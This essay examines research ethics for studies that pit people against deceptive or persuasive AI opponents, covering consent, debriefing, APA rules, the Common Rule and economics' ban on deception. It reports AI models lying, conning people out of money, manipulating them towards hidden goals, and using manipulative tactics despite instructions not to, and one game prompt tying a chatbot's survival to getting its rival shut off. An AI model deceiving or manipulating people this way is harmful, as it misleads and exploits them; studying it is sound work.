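# Research ethics for exposing the public to deceptive and persuasive AI opponents

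## People against AI opponents built to mislead: the ethical question

Research ethics consists of the rules and arguments about how investigators may treat the people they study. Since 2022, a new kind of study has challenged them. Researchers and website operators set members of the public against AI opponents. These are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, given a goal that conflicts with what the person wants or needs to know. The goal may be to win a game, change the person's mind or hide a fact.

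*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game offered to visitors at an Italian science festival. In one scenario, somebody has stolen bank passwords from a fictional university, and the suspects are two of its chatbots. The player knows that exactly one of them is allowed to lie about the case, and she can ask each chatbot four questions. She asks the first what it was doing at the time of the theft, and it replies that it spent a quiet evening handling students' requests, which may be true. After her questions, she picks one chatbot to shut off, and the screen shows her which was the liar.

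It is hard to see how the operators wronged her, since they told her beforehand that she might be lied to, and afterwards identified the liar and left the transcript open for her to reread. Their conduct would be harder to defend if they had not mentioned lying, if they had not told her she was talking with a machine, if the chatbot had argued for a real conspiracy theory instead of a made-up alibi, or if they had published what she typed. Researchers have done most of these things to real participants.

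### Why the tests need real people

Developers already test whether one model can persuade another, which avoids the need for human consent, but simulated victims do not behave like real ones. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into handing over money. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried the same con on people in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57 per cent against a model. In Fan's comparison group, whose members had only watched a video on the history of AI, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay. The group had 133 members spread over three scenarios, so the human figure rests on a few dozen people. They also knew that no money would leave their accounts, which should have made agreeing easier, so the real gap may be wider.

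More generally, models are poor at imitating how people change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares simulated participants with the people they were meant to match. The simulated participants revised their beliefs more often than the people did, but in smaller steps, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing.

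Automated tests of persuasion rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on fifteen models. Across the eight tests reliable enough to compare, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Seven different models came first on at least one test. If the tests measured a single ability, their rankings would be roughly the same. They differ partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can mean unwillingness rather than inability.

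Counting the manipulative tactics in a model's replies does not reliably measure its effect on people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, a model instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3 per cent of its replies. A model with the same hidden goal but no such instructions did so in 8.8 per cent. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how many people the two versions swayed.

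This is a good reason to run some human studies, but not to run just any study. Dementaviciute and colleagues defend automated tests partly because it would be unethical to try some forms of persuasion on anyone. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they think it is indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

### Who deceives whom

These studies can involve two kinds of deception, which are easy to confuse. Researchers deceive participants when the study's design gives them a false belief about its purpose, procedure or stakes, or about their partner. The AI opponent deceives participants when it says misleading things during the exchange, whether or not anyone warned them that it might.

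Deception by investigators and deception by an AI can occur separately. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a placebo study in which the investigators misled participants about the AI support they were supposedly receiving. No model lied to the participants, and they faced no opponent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the chatbot argued for conspiracy theories, but the investigators did not hide that it was an AI, and they warned in the consent statement that information in the study might be inaccurate.

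| | The AI does not mislead | The AI misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher is open | Fan and colleagues: an agent asks for a donation to Save the Children, and participants know that the scenario is simulated | *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*: a chatbot argues for conspiracy theories after a warning about accuracy |
| The researcher deceives | *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*: participants hold a false belief about AI support | Akbulut and colleagues: a model manipulates people towards a hidden goal, behind a cover story |

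A single study can fall into more than one cell. Fan and colleagues used the same open consent procedure for the con artist as for the charity appeal, and one participant agreed to pay because the model had promised a refund. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants that they were trying out an investment or health platform, and asked others to donate to civic charities that did not exist. They barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the charities. In one arm, they instructed the model not to deceive. A participant in that arm could have heard nothing false from the AI and still held several false beliefs about the study until the end.

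Persuasion is distinct from deception. It means changing what someone believes or does by argument or appeal, and the content may be true. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes the success of AI dialogues in weakening conspiracy beliefs mainly to relevant, well-reasoned counter-evidence. True statements can also deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers truthfully that her former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before.

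Definitions of deception written for people usually depend on what the speaker believes, which makes them awkward to apply to a chatbot. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) instead uses behaviour to distinguish persuasion from deception, so nobody has to decide whether the program believes anything. A system that promotes a claim is persuading if it otherwise operates as though the claim were true, and deceiving if it does not.

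### A bluff, and a lie about the game

*The Moral Poker Face*, an essay on the ethics of bluffing, argues that deception is acceptable in poker because the players know that bluffing is part of the game, knowledge that people lack in everyday life. Some philosophers go further and deny that a bluff is a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a liar betrays trust that the listener had good reason to give. On their view, the guilty chatbot's false alibi is not a lie, because the player has no reason to take a suspect at its word. The traditional definition counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it, so a human suspect who gave the same alibi would be lying.

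The festival player distrusts the chatbot suspects, but she trusts the operators to tell her the truth about the rules. If they had told her that only one chatbot might lie when both might, or that nobody would keep the conversation when they planned to study it, they would have lied about the game itself, which the conventions of bluffing don't allow.

A fair warning does not address every harm a bluff can cause. A false alibi for an imaginary theft stops mattering when the game ends, but a player may go on believing a false claim about a real event. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong of bypassing someone's capacity to reason whether or not the attempt works, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. A player who knowingly asks to be fooled has a much weaker complaint about the process, but her consent does not correct any false belief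 she keeps after the game.

### Consent, omission and debriefing

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after investigators have explained what will happen, what the risks are and that the person may stop. The US federal rules, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, require investigators to provide the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. How far investigators may depart from full disclosure depends partly on their discipline, since psychology permits deception under certain conditions and experimental economics forbids it.

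Much of the dispute concerns omission, which means withholding something the participant would want to know without saying anything false. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the investigators did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. Two review bodies approved the work and every participant consented. Still, a participant who mistook an AI for a person held the same false belief that a lie would have given her.

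Investigators can at least tell participants that some information is being withheld. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), they told participants that they would talk with an AI and that the consent form did not describe every detail of the study. They did not disclose the incentive behind the AI's side of the conversation. This is a mild version of authorised deception, in which people agree in advance that some details will be false or withheld.

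In a debriefing after the study, the investigators explain what they did, why, and what was untrue. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) debriefed participants in stages, revealing the chatbot's conversational strategies during an interview before giving the full explanation and a chance to withdraw data. A corrective debriefing also refutes the false claims, to try to restore what the person believed before. In the conspiracy theory study described above, everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

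An ethics committee reviews research on people before it begins. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and has at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution. Much depends on whether the committee judges a study to be minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. This standard is hard to apply to AI opponents because daily life already includes scams, advertising and persuasive chatbots. A committee that took all of them as its baseline could approve a fairly aggressive design with little scrutiny.

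### The harms at stake

Starace and colleagues name three risks from deceptive characters in games: players may confide personal details, lose money, or come away with altered judgement. Experiments and public platforms add further risks.

- False beliefs may last, above all when they concern the real world and the person has no occasion to check them again.
- People may lose money. Those whom the con artist persuaded in Fan's comparison group offered about $61 on average, none of it collected. Akbulut's American participants in the policy task believed that they could give away some or all of a $3 bonus.
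- Being fooled can distress or humiliate, and an honest debriefing is often the moment when the person finds out.
- A friendly partner draws out private details, which then sit in a log that other people may read.
- Trust in later studies may fall. Fan's team and the investigators behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* both used Prolific, a website where many laboratories find volunteers. A person misled by one team may arrive suspicious at the next team's study.
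- A community that hosts the study, such as a forum or a gaming league, may suffer as a whole, including members who never met the AI. The US rules define a human subject as a living individual, so the community as such falls outside the definition.

These harms differ in how severe they are, whether they can be reversed, how many people they affect and how well those people can protect themselves. Starace and colleagues score research on each of these dimensions and base the overall rating on the worst score, because averaging the scores could obscure a single grave risk.

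### What changes when the confederate is a machine

Experimenters have long used confederates, people who work for the investigator while posing as strangers or fellow participants. The old rules for this practice were developed for human confederates. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) tested language models in the role and noted that earlier artificial confederates had done only limited tasks.

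Human confederates are scarce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants assigned to a human persuader were less often matched with a partner, because a persuader had to be available. A model is always available, so a badly designed protocol can reach thousands of people before anyone reconsiders it.

A model can also tailor its approach to each person. Fan and colleagues had their agents adapt to participants' demographics. It is unclear how much this adds. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to a psychological profile persuaded significantly better, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Even if the effect is small, the investigator is giving participants' personal information to the opponent.

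An AI opponent can also be optimised to achieve a particular result, whereas a human confederate typically plays a part. Candussio and colleagues told each of their two chatbots, including the truthful one, that its survival depended on making the detective shut off the other. Developers can start with systems that already persuade people better than human experts do, then keep adjusting prompts and training towards whatever influences people most.

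The hardest difference for a committee is that nobody approves a model's words in advance. The committee can read a human confederate's script, but it sees only the instructions given to a model. The guilty chatbot in the festival game is allowed but not required to lie, so the model determines when it does. In an extension of the game that the festival did not use, a second model generates the whole deception strategy, which is hidden from the player. The 8.8 per cent of replies that were manipulative in the DeepMind study came from a model instructed not to deceive. Human confederates improvise too, but an investigator can train them, question them afterwards and expect them to notice a participant in tears. With a model, the investigator has to read the transcript to learn what the participant was told, and a debriefing written beforehand cannot refute falsehoods the model made up during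 the conversation.

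## How psychology permits deception: justification, consent and debriefing

Psychologists may lie to the people they study, but only under conditions. The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body in the United States, sets five of them in Standard 8.07 of its ethics code:

1. The study has enough scientific, educational or applied value to justify the deception.
2. No effective procedure without deception is feasible.
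3. Investigators do not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
4. They explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part, and at the latest when data collection ends.
5. They let the person withdraw her data.

The standard does not define deception. Hilbig and Thielmann's *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* (2021) follows the common view among researchers that deception means stating something false, and that not disclosing a hypothesis does not count. Universities differ on whether investigators must debrief participants after withholding information. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires debriefing for omissions as well as lies, while Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete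 Disclosure* (2023) exempts many studies that only withhold information. So an investigator who never mentions that a debating partner is a machine may have to debrief participants at one university but not at another.

The code lets psychologists judge for themselves whether a study's value justifies deception and whether an honest alternative is feasible, although they have an interest in the answer. An ethics committee may check that judgement, but the check is evidently not strict, since Hilbig and Thielmann note that many of the studies they reviewed used deception when an honest design was feasible. The code also lets psychologists wait until data collection ends to explain the deception, and data collection can last for months.

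A companion rule, Standard 8.08, requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they are aware of. This works well when the investigators wrote the lie, because they know what to correct. But if a language model made it up, a team that never reads the transcripts could comply with the rule's wording and still leave participants misinformed.

The American Psychological Association's (APA) draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) prohibits deception where severe distress is foreseeable, which is stricter than forbidding investigators to deceive people about such research. Other requirements are weaker. The study's value no longer has to be "significant", and psychologists need only correct the misconceptions that participants express, so they need not correct a participant who believes an invented statistic but doesn't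 mention it. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) expected another draft and round of comments, and the programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still described the revision as under way.

### From Milgram to authorised deception

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale between 1960 and 1964, as Kimmel recounts in *Deception in psychological research* (2011). Participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another volunteer. According to a course text, Gureckis Lab's *Research Ethics*, the volunteer was a confederate and his screams were a recording. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Most continued, and the experience put them under severe stress.

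The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that people come to a laboratory trusting the experimenter, and that tricking them into apparent cruelty could damage both that trust and their view of themselves. Milgram replied that most of his participants later told him they were glad to have taken part. Standard 8.07 is largely consistent with Baumrind's view. Milgram could perhaps have argued that he did not foresee the distress in his first sessions, but he could hardly have argued this about the last ones.

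The APA tightened its conditions for deception gradually. Its 1982 wording, reproduced in Athabasca University's *Principle E*, required investigators to weigh the study's value, look for alternatives and give participants an explanation as soon as possible. Those conditions did not include a right for participants to withdraw their data.

By the 1990s, as Wendler (1996) described in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, ethicists and researchers were at a standoff, with ethicists calling deception unacceptable and researchers calling it necessary. Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed authorised deception to resolve it. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005), Miller, Wendler and Swartzman object to Standard 8.07 on the grounds that some people would refuse to join any study that deceives them, and an investigator who conceals the deception takes that choice away.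 Debriefing may reduce the harm, but it doesn't cancel the wrong, just as paying damages for negligence doesn't cancel the violation of a person's rights.

They would have the consent form state that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". It would add that the deception is necessary, that an independent committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that an explanation will follow. The idea had precursors in the 1970s, and the works Miller and colleagues cite for it include one by Milgram.

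Investigators worry that warning participants about deception will make them suspicious and spoil the data. Miller and colleagues review two experiments that found no such effect. In 1974, David Holmes and David Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful shocks, which never came. They had warned one group that a few experiments use deception. The warned students reported as much anxiety as the others and showed no difference in pulse or breathing rate. In 1986, Richard Wiener and Patricia Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a real rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Half had read a consent form warning that they might be "purposefully misinformed", but this did not change how they assigned responsibility.

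This support is weak because psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone warns them, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, and a study of 68 people can easily miss a moderate effect. Neither experiment involved an opponent trying to change anyone's mind, and a person who knows that she will be misled may well argue harder against a chatbot. Warnings could also put people off volunteering, but Miller and colleagues argue persuasively that people who decline once they know did not want to be deceived, and that investigators should not recruit them by keeping quiet.

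Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, considers authorised deception promising but too vague, because a person who agrees to be misled about "certain aspects" hardly knows what she is agreeing to. Um suggests two refinements. In disjunctive informing, the investigator tells participants the possibilities, such as that a pill may be an active drug or a sugar pill, without revealing which one applies. In domain specification, the investigator names the subject on which participants may be deceived and promises honesty about everything else. The festival detective game does both, since it warns players that one of the two suspects may lie about the case.

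Um also rejects the defence that most people would not mind, because the particular person being deceived must agree, and she needs no good reason to refuse. Opinion surveys would also give investigators little support. In the interviews in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, potential participants generally did not regard deception as wrong in itself, but they reached no consensus on any of the proposed ways of handling it.

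### Two routes through the US federal rules

The Common Rule, the regulations on human research that many US federal agencies share, gives investigators two ways to run a study without telling participants everything.

One exemption, for benign behavioural interventions, frees a study from most of the rule's requirements. The eCFR text limits it to adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to data collection. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no significant lasting harm likely, and the investigator must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the listed examples. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions: the records do not readily identify anyone, their disclosure would not damage the participants, or a committee conducts a limited review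 of the safeguards.

If a study deceives people about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if they agreed to take part after being told that they would be unaware of these or misled about them. The law therefore requires authorised deception in this one category. The requirement does not seem to apply to a game whose players know that the AI may lie, because they are not deceived about the research itself. The investigator would still have to show that the lies are unlikely to do lasting harm, which is easy for a lie about an imaginary theft and harder for a false claim about vaccines.

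The Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2017), published non-binding advice from an expert committee on how to apply the exemption. In one of the committee's examples, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, knowing that they will learn certain aspects of the research only at the end. The investigators are secretly comparing tipping policies, and the committee thought that the study qualified. In another, college students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects every one of them. These students also agree to take part knowing that the team is withholding something, but the committee refused the exemption because many of them would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, both when rejected and when debriefed.

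The other route is a waiver or alteration of consent, which requires no warning. An ethics committee may grant it after finding that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the investigators could not practicably carry it out otherwise;
- they could not practicably do without identifiable private information, if they use any;
- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
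- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

A committee that alters consent may drop specific items, such as the purpose of the study, but it must keep the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want. A committee that waives consent entirely may drop that requirement too, so the rule, read literally, makes it easier to tell people nothing about a study than to leave out a few details.

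The University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022) requires expedited review for an otherwise exempt study if the consent form does not disclose the deception. This is a small increase in scrutiny, because the Common Rule allows a single experienced reviewer to conduct an expedited review, and only the full committee can reject the study.

| | APA Standard 8.07 | Exemption | Waiver or alteration |
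|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the study will mislead | No | Yes | No |
| Limit on harm | No deception about research likely to cause pain or severe distress | Harmless, painless, and no reason to expect offence or embarrassment | Minimal risk |
| Proof that honesty would not work | Yes | No | Yes, the study must be impracticable otherwise |
| Explanation afterwards | Yes | Optional | Whenever appropriate |
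| Right to withdraw data after learning of the deception | Yes | No | No |

An investigator can thus satisfy the APA without warning participants about the deception, or qualify for the exemption without telling them afterwards what was false. She can also do both, and there is a strong case for this when an AI opponent improvises. The warning protects participants' choice to take part, and the debriefing is the only opportunity to address whatever the model told them.

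### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover a private company that funds its own online game in a field where no agency imposes the rule, regardless of how many people the game deceives. The rule would apply if a university partner brought in a federal grant for the study.

The activity must also be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that adjusts its chatbot to keep players entertained can plausibly say it isn't doing research. That claim is weaker if the company publishes a ranking of which models deceive people best, since the definition includes testing and evaluation. Without the federal connection, though, the rule doesn't apply even to an obvious experiment.

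The APA's code binds only the association's members and psychologists whose employers or licensing boards have adopted it, so it doesn't cover a computer scientist who builds a persuasion game. The draft code would require psychologists who work outside any institution to meet standards comparable to those of committee-approved studies. This is sensible, but most people building these games are probably not psychologists.

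### When the participant closes the browser

Both the APA's code and authorised deception rely on debriefing participants at the end of the study. Investigators can usually do this in a laboratory before participants leave, but an online participant can close the window halfway through. She then never learns of the deception and has no informed chance to withdraw her data. In studies with an AI opponent, the participants who leave early may be the ones who were upset by talking to it.

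Hilbig and Thielmann checked how often researchers make sure that people who drop out of deceptive online studies are debriefed. Starting from a review of 770 studies of prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and cooperation, of which 157 took place online, they found 42 published online studies that used deception. Only 14 of the published reports mentioned debriefing, and none described a safeguard for people who dropped out. Hilbig and Thielmann then wrote to the investigators. About 56 per cent replied, and all confirmed that dropouts had received no debriefing. Several had told participants at the outset that they could withdraw their data, but that is little use to people who don't know they were deceived.

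The sample covers one field, and nobody knows how the other 44 per cent would have answered. Still, if safeguards were common, the sample should have included at least one. Hilbig and Thielmann regard such studies as violations of psychology's own ethical standards, and blame committees and journal editors for allowing them.

Their first recommendation is to stop deceiving people, online or anywhere else. For investigators who will not stop, they compare several ways to handle participants who leave before the debriefing. A "leave the study" button on every page could lead to a debriefing, but only if people click it instead of closing the window. A script could display the debriefing automatically when the window closes, but some browsers block such scripts. Discarding incomplete records removes these participants' data but still leaves them misinformed.

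Some researchers prefer to collect participants' email addresses before the study starts. Each person receives a random code with two links, one for taking part and the other for withdrawing their data later. The investigator stores the addresses separately from the codes and answers, so she can debrief everyone without knowing which answers are theirs. If data protection law or a recruitment site forbids collecting addresses, the site can usually pass on a message.

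The recruitment site Prolific has adopted some of psychology's rules on deception. Its *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* requires investigators to invite only people who have said they would be comfortable in deceptive studies. Investigators must debrief participants fully and should let them withdraw consent afterwards. They must also plan for participants who leave early or run out of time, for example by explaining the deception on screen immediately after it happens or by sending a follow-up message.

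A general opt-in to deceptive studies probably does not satisfy the Common Rule's exemption, which requires a person to agree to take part in research that she knows will mislead her. Participants cannot see which screening questions a study has applied, so someone who ticked the box months ago does not know that today's study is deceptive. An investigator who wants the exemption should warn participants about the deception in her own consent form.

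Prolific is stricter about personal data. It forbids investigators even to simulate collecting such data, for instance through a fake identity check, even with a disclaimer. It would therefore prohibit a test of whether a chatbot can talk people into uploading a passport, even if the upload button did nothing. But Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* asks for ethics approval only if the investigator's institution or company requires it, so the site does not make up for a private company's lack of an ethics committee.

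### A chatbot presented as a human debater

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far a chatbot can shift opinions on rent control. She tells 500 volunteers that they will debate another participant, then connects each of them to a language model instructed to argue against whatever view they hold. Prolific would allow this study. The first example of a deceptive study in its guide for volunteers, *What are deception studies?*, is an AI bot that people take for another participant.

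The study's value is easy to defend because people do meet undisclosed bots online, but the requirement that no honest alternative be feasible is much harder to meet. The researcher could tell volunteers that their partner may be a person or a program, and make this true by recruiting some human debaters. If she only wants to measure how well the model argues, she has no need to lie. She needs to lie only if she is studying how people are affected by believing their partner is human, and even then she ought to run a pilot to see whether the honest wording changes the result.

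Discussing rent control is unlikely to cause severe distress. But a volunteer who believes she is talking to a fellow tenant might mention an eviction if the model's questions turn to her own housing. Learning afterwards that she confided in a machine could embarrass her, much like the staged rejection on the dating app. The investigator can reduce this risk by instructing the model to avoid questions about personal circumstances and checking early transcripts for them.

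To use the exemption, the researcher must warn people that the study will mislead them. Um's domain specification fails here, because a warning about the opponent's identity would reveal the deception. The broader wording that Miller and colleagues propose would work. If she will not give even that broader warning, she needs a waiver or alteration of consent, and her committee has to ask whether a reasonable person would want to know that the opponent is a machine. Many people surely would. In that case an alteration is hard to justify on the literal reading, and the committee would have to waive consent altogether, even though participants are able to give it.

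The debriefing has to correct both the belief that the partner was human and any false claims the AI made, such as an invented figure for rents in Berlin. One sentence is enough to reveal that the partner was an AI, but correcting its claims requires someone to check the transcript, or at least give every volunteer a reliable summary of the evidence. Experiments with conspiracy theories have tested how well such corrections restore people's earlier beliefs.

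The investigator should measure opinions as soon as the debate ends, reveal the deception on the next screen, and ask about age and education last, so that anyone who quits during those final questions has already seen the explanation. Volunteers who quit during the debate should get the explanation in a message through Prolific. If she does all this, she has a respectable case under Standard 8.07, provided that an honest version of the study would have failed. Even then, the lie may make volunteers less likely to trust later investigators, which is the main reason economists forbid deception.

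## Why experimental economics forbids lying to participants

Experimental economists study bargaining, cooperation and risk by having people play simple games, usually for real money. Psychology's rules let investigators weigh a lie against the value of the study, but in experimental economics, lying to participants usually makes a study unpublishable. The journal Experimental Economics accepts submissions only if the study does not deceive participants (*About this journal*), and Gneezy (2026) writes in *Experimental methods* that most economics journals take the same position.

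The rule already affects research on AI. *Reminder* (Serra-Garcia, 2025) invited submissions to a special issue of the same journal on how people interact with language models and other algorithms. A team that told volunteers their chatbot opponent was a person could not publish there.

Referees enforce the rule unevenly. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015) reports that when the economist Krawczyk surveyed his colleagues, 60 per cent said they had reviewed a paper they considered deceptive. Of these, 33 per cent said they would always recommend rejecting such a paper, 52 per cent would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15 per cent would give it little weight. Since January 2026, the Econometric Society has required anyone submitting an experiment to its journals to report any use of deception.

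Laboratories have more direct power because they control access to volunteers. The *No-deception policy* of COBE Lab, at Aarhus University in Denmark, forbids investigators to pass off a computer as another participant. Investigators who cannot avoid deception may still use the rooms, but they must recruit their own volunteers and keep the laboratory's logo off their consent and payment forms. In the debriefing, they must explain that the laboratory would not have allowed the deception if the volunteers had come from its own pool.

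### What economists count as a lie

Economists usually define deception narrowly. The economist John Hey distinguished "between not telling subjects things and telling them the wrong things", and counted only the second as deception. Gneezy observes that economists forbid lying to participants but often tolerate true statements that mislead them.

COBE Lab is stricter, and treats withholding information with intent to deceive as deception. In its example, nobody says anything false, but an assistant collects participants' answer sheets and throws them in a bin while they watch, so that they think they can cheat unseen, then retrieves the sheets once they have left. The lab does let investigators withhold a specific research question, provided they can assume that participants would still consent if they knew it.

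### Why one investigator's lie costs the others

Gneezy traces the rule to the economist Vernon Smith, who argued for it in print in 1976 and later wrote, "My real reason was that it is immoral." Smith and his colleagues also needed to persuade economic theorists that their experiments were clean tests, and to set themselves apart from psychologists. Morality alone cannot explain the present rule, because economists accept audit studies, in which researchers test for discrimination by posing as car buyers or job applicants. The researchers lie to salespeople and take up time that could have gone to real customers.

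The main practical reason is that investigators need to control what participants believe. In the dictator game, an investigator gives a player $10 and invites her to share it with a stranger in another room, who has no say in the matter. If she keeps everything, the investigator would like to conclude that she cares little about fairness to strangers. But a player who suspects that the other room is empty might keep the money even if she cares about fairness. Her behaviour depends on her preferences, options and beliefs, so the investigator can infer her preferences only by knowing her options and beliefs.

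People who learn that earlier investigators lied have some reason to doubt the next investigator's instructions. Hersch describes an economics experiment from 1984 whose investigators told participants that exactly 100 people were taking part. There were five, because paying 100 would have cost too much.

Trust is therefore a public good. Every investigator who recruits from a subject pool, the shared population of volunteers, relies on it. An investigator who lies gets the whole benefit of her study, while the loss of trust mostly harms the others. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, told Gneezy half in jest that the journal might publish a paper that used deception but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.

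Hersch points out that this argument applies to more than explicit lies. If participants learn that some of the other "players" were simulated, they will trust the next set of instructions less, even if nobody said that all the players were human. Economists are therefore inconsistent if they ban false statements because of the damage to the participant pool but publish studies that mislead by omission. This seems right, and it matters a great deal for AI opponents, because a volunteer who discovers that she spent twenty minutes arguing with a chatbot will hardly care whether the instructions said "another participant" or let her assume it.

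### What people do after an investigator deceives them

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the argument by deceiving people. They recruited 261 volunteers from a pool at the University of California, Berkeley, where investigators normally may not lie. The volunteers played a trust game in which one player received $20 and chose how much to send to a partner, the investigators tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. In five sessions, 132 people played with one another. In five more, 129 people thought they were playing with one another, but each played with a program built to copy the play of earlier participants. They learned the truth while waiting for their cheques.

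Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study, with an extra $10 for coming. Of the deceived participants, 51 per cent returned, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Gneezy writes that significantly fewer deceived participants came back, but a gap of this size could easily be chance. The gap was much larger among women, with 43 per cent of those deceived returning compared with 66 per cent of the others. Deceived men were more likely to return than other men (65 per cent compared with 48), although the evidence for this is weaker. When Jamison and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only the result for women remained statistically significant.

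Luck may also have affected who returned. The investigators paid each person for one randomly chosen round, and the last round was usually the least profitable. Among people whose pay came from that round, 40 per cent of the deceived returned, against 62 per cent of the others. The deceived participants may have wondered whether the investigators had also rigged the draw.

Those who returned played three games. Jamison and colleagues expected people who had met one fake partner to doubt the next, and so to give less in a dictator game and cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The two groups' results barely differed. In the dictator game, deceived players kept an average of $14.92 of their $20 and the others kept $14.58. In the prisoner's dilemma, 68 per cent of deceived players chose to betray, compared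 with 65 per cent of the others.

The difference appeared unexpectedly in a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles that involved no partner. Nine of the 65 deceived players (13.8 per cent) switched back and forth inconsistently, compared with two of the 77 others (2.6 per cent). Perhaps the deceived players no longer took the task seriously, or perhaps more careful people had stayed away. Either would harm later research, but the argument predicts suspicion about partners instead.

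Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, cite a replication that lost only 8 per cent of its participants between the two stages and found no differences in behaviour. They also ran two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 people, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants flipped coins or rolled a die in private and reported the results, knowing which results would earn them more, so they could cheat. The investigators told some participants the true purpose of the study and gave others a false one. They told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to provoke suspicion. That group became more suspicious but was no more or less honest than the rest.

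In a study summarised by the Psychonomic Society, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch had more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools play games about dividing money, including the dictator game, without deceiving them. They then asked participants whether they had suspected a trick and whether earlier studies had deceived them. People who had been deceived before were no more suspicious than the rest, and suspicious people played much as trusting people did. The researchers estimated from the data that suspicion was over 30 times more likely to have had no effect than to have had one.

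The economists' prediction thus has little experimental support so far. But Krasnow and colleagues could not study people who had left their participant pools in disgust, and they did not assign suspicion at random. Rahwan and colleagues tested a mild deception in a task with no partner. None of these experiments involved an opponent trying to change a participant's mind, and doubts about who is talking could matter more in that situation.

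### What economists and students object to

A worldwide survey that Gneezy discusses asked 788 experimental economists and 445 students about practices on the border of deception. The students came from the volunteer lists of economics laboratories in Santa Barbara, Arizona and Nottingham. On a scale from 1 to 7, both groups rated how deceptive each practice was and how appropriate it would be if the research question were important and there were no other good way to answer it.

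| Practice | Deceptive: economists | Deceptive: students | Appropriate: economists | Appropriate: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using scripted confederates or computers without saying so | 5.33 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 5.29 |
| Reporting an average without saying that the sample is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 5.08 |
| Not telling people that they are in a field experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 | 5.25 | 4.67 |
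| Using people's answers in ways they do not know about | 3.18 | 3.72 | 5.19 | 4.99 |

Economists rated undisclosed confederates and computers as the most deceptive of the seven practices in the survey, even though the description they read included no false statement, only that the experimenter does not tell participants. If they shared Hey's view that omission is not deception, they should have rated this practice near the bottom. When the omission concerns the nature of the partner, they seem to agree with Hersch that it is deceptive.

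Students minded bots less than economists did, even though their version of the question said that participants "are led to believe" they are dealing with someone like themselves. They objected more than economists to being in an experiment without knowing it. A chatbot posing as a participant in a paid study would therefore trouble economists more than volunteers, while an unannounced experiment on a public website would trouble volunteers more.

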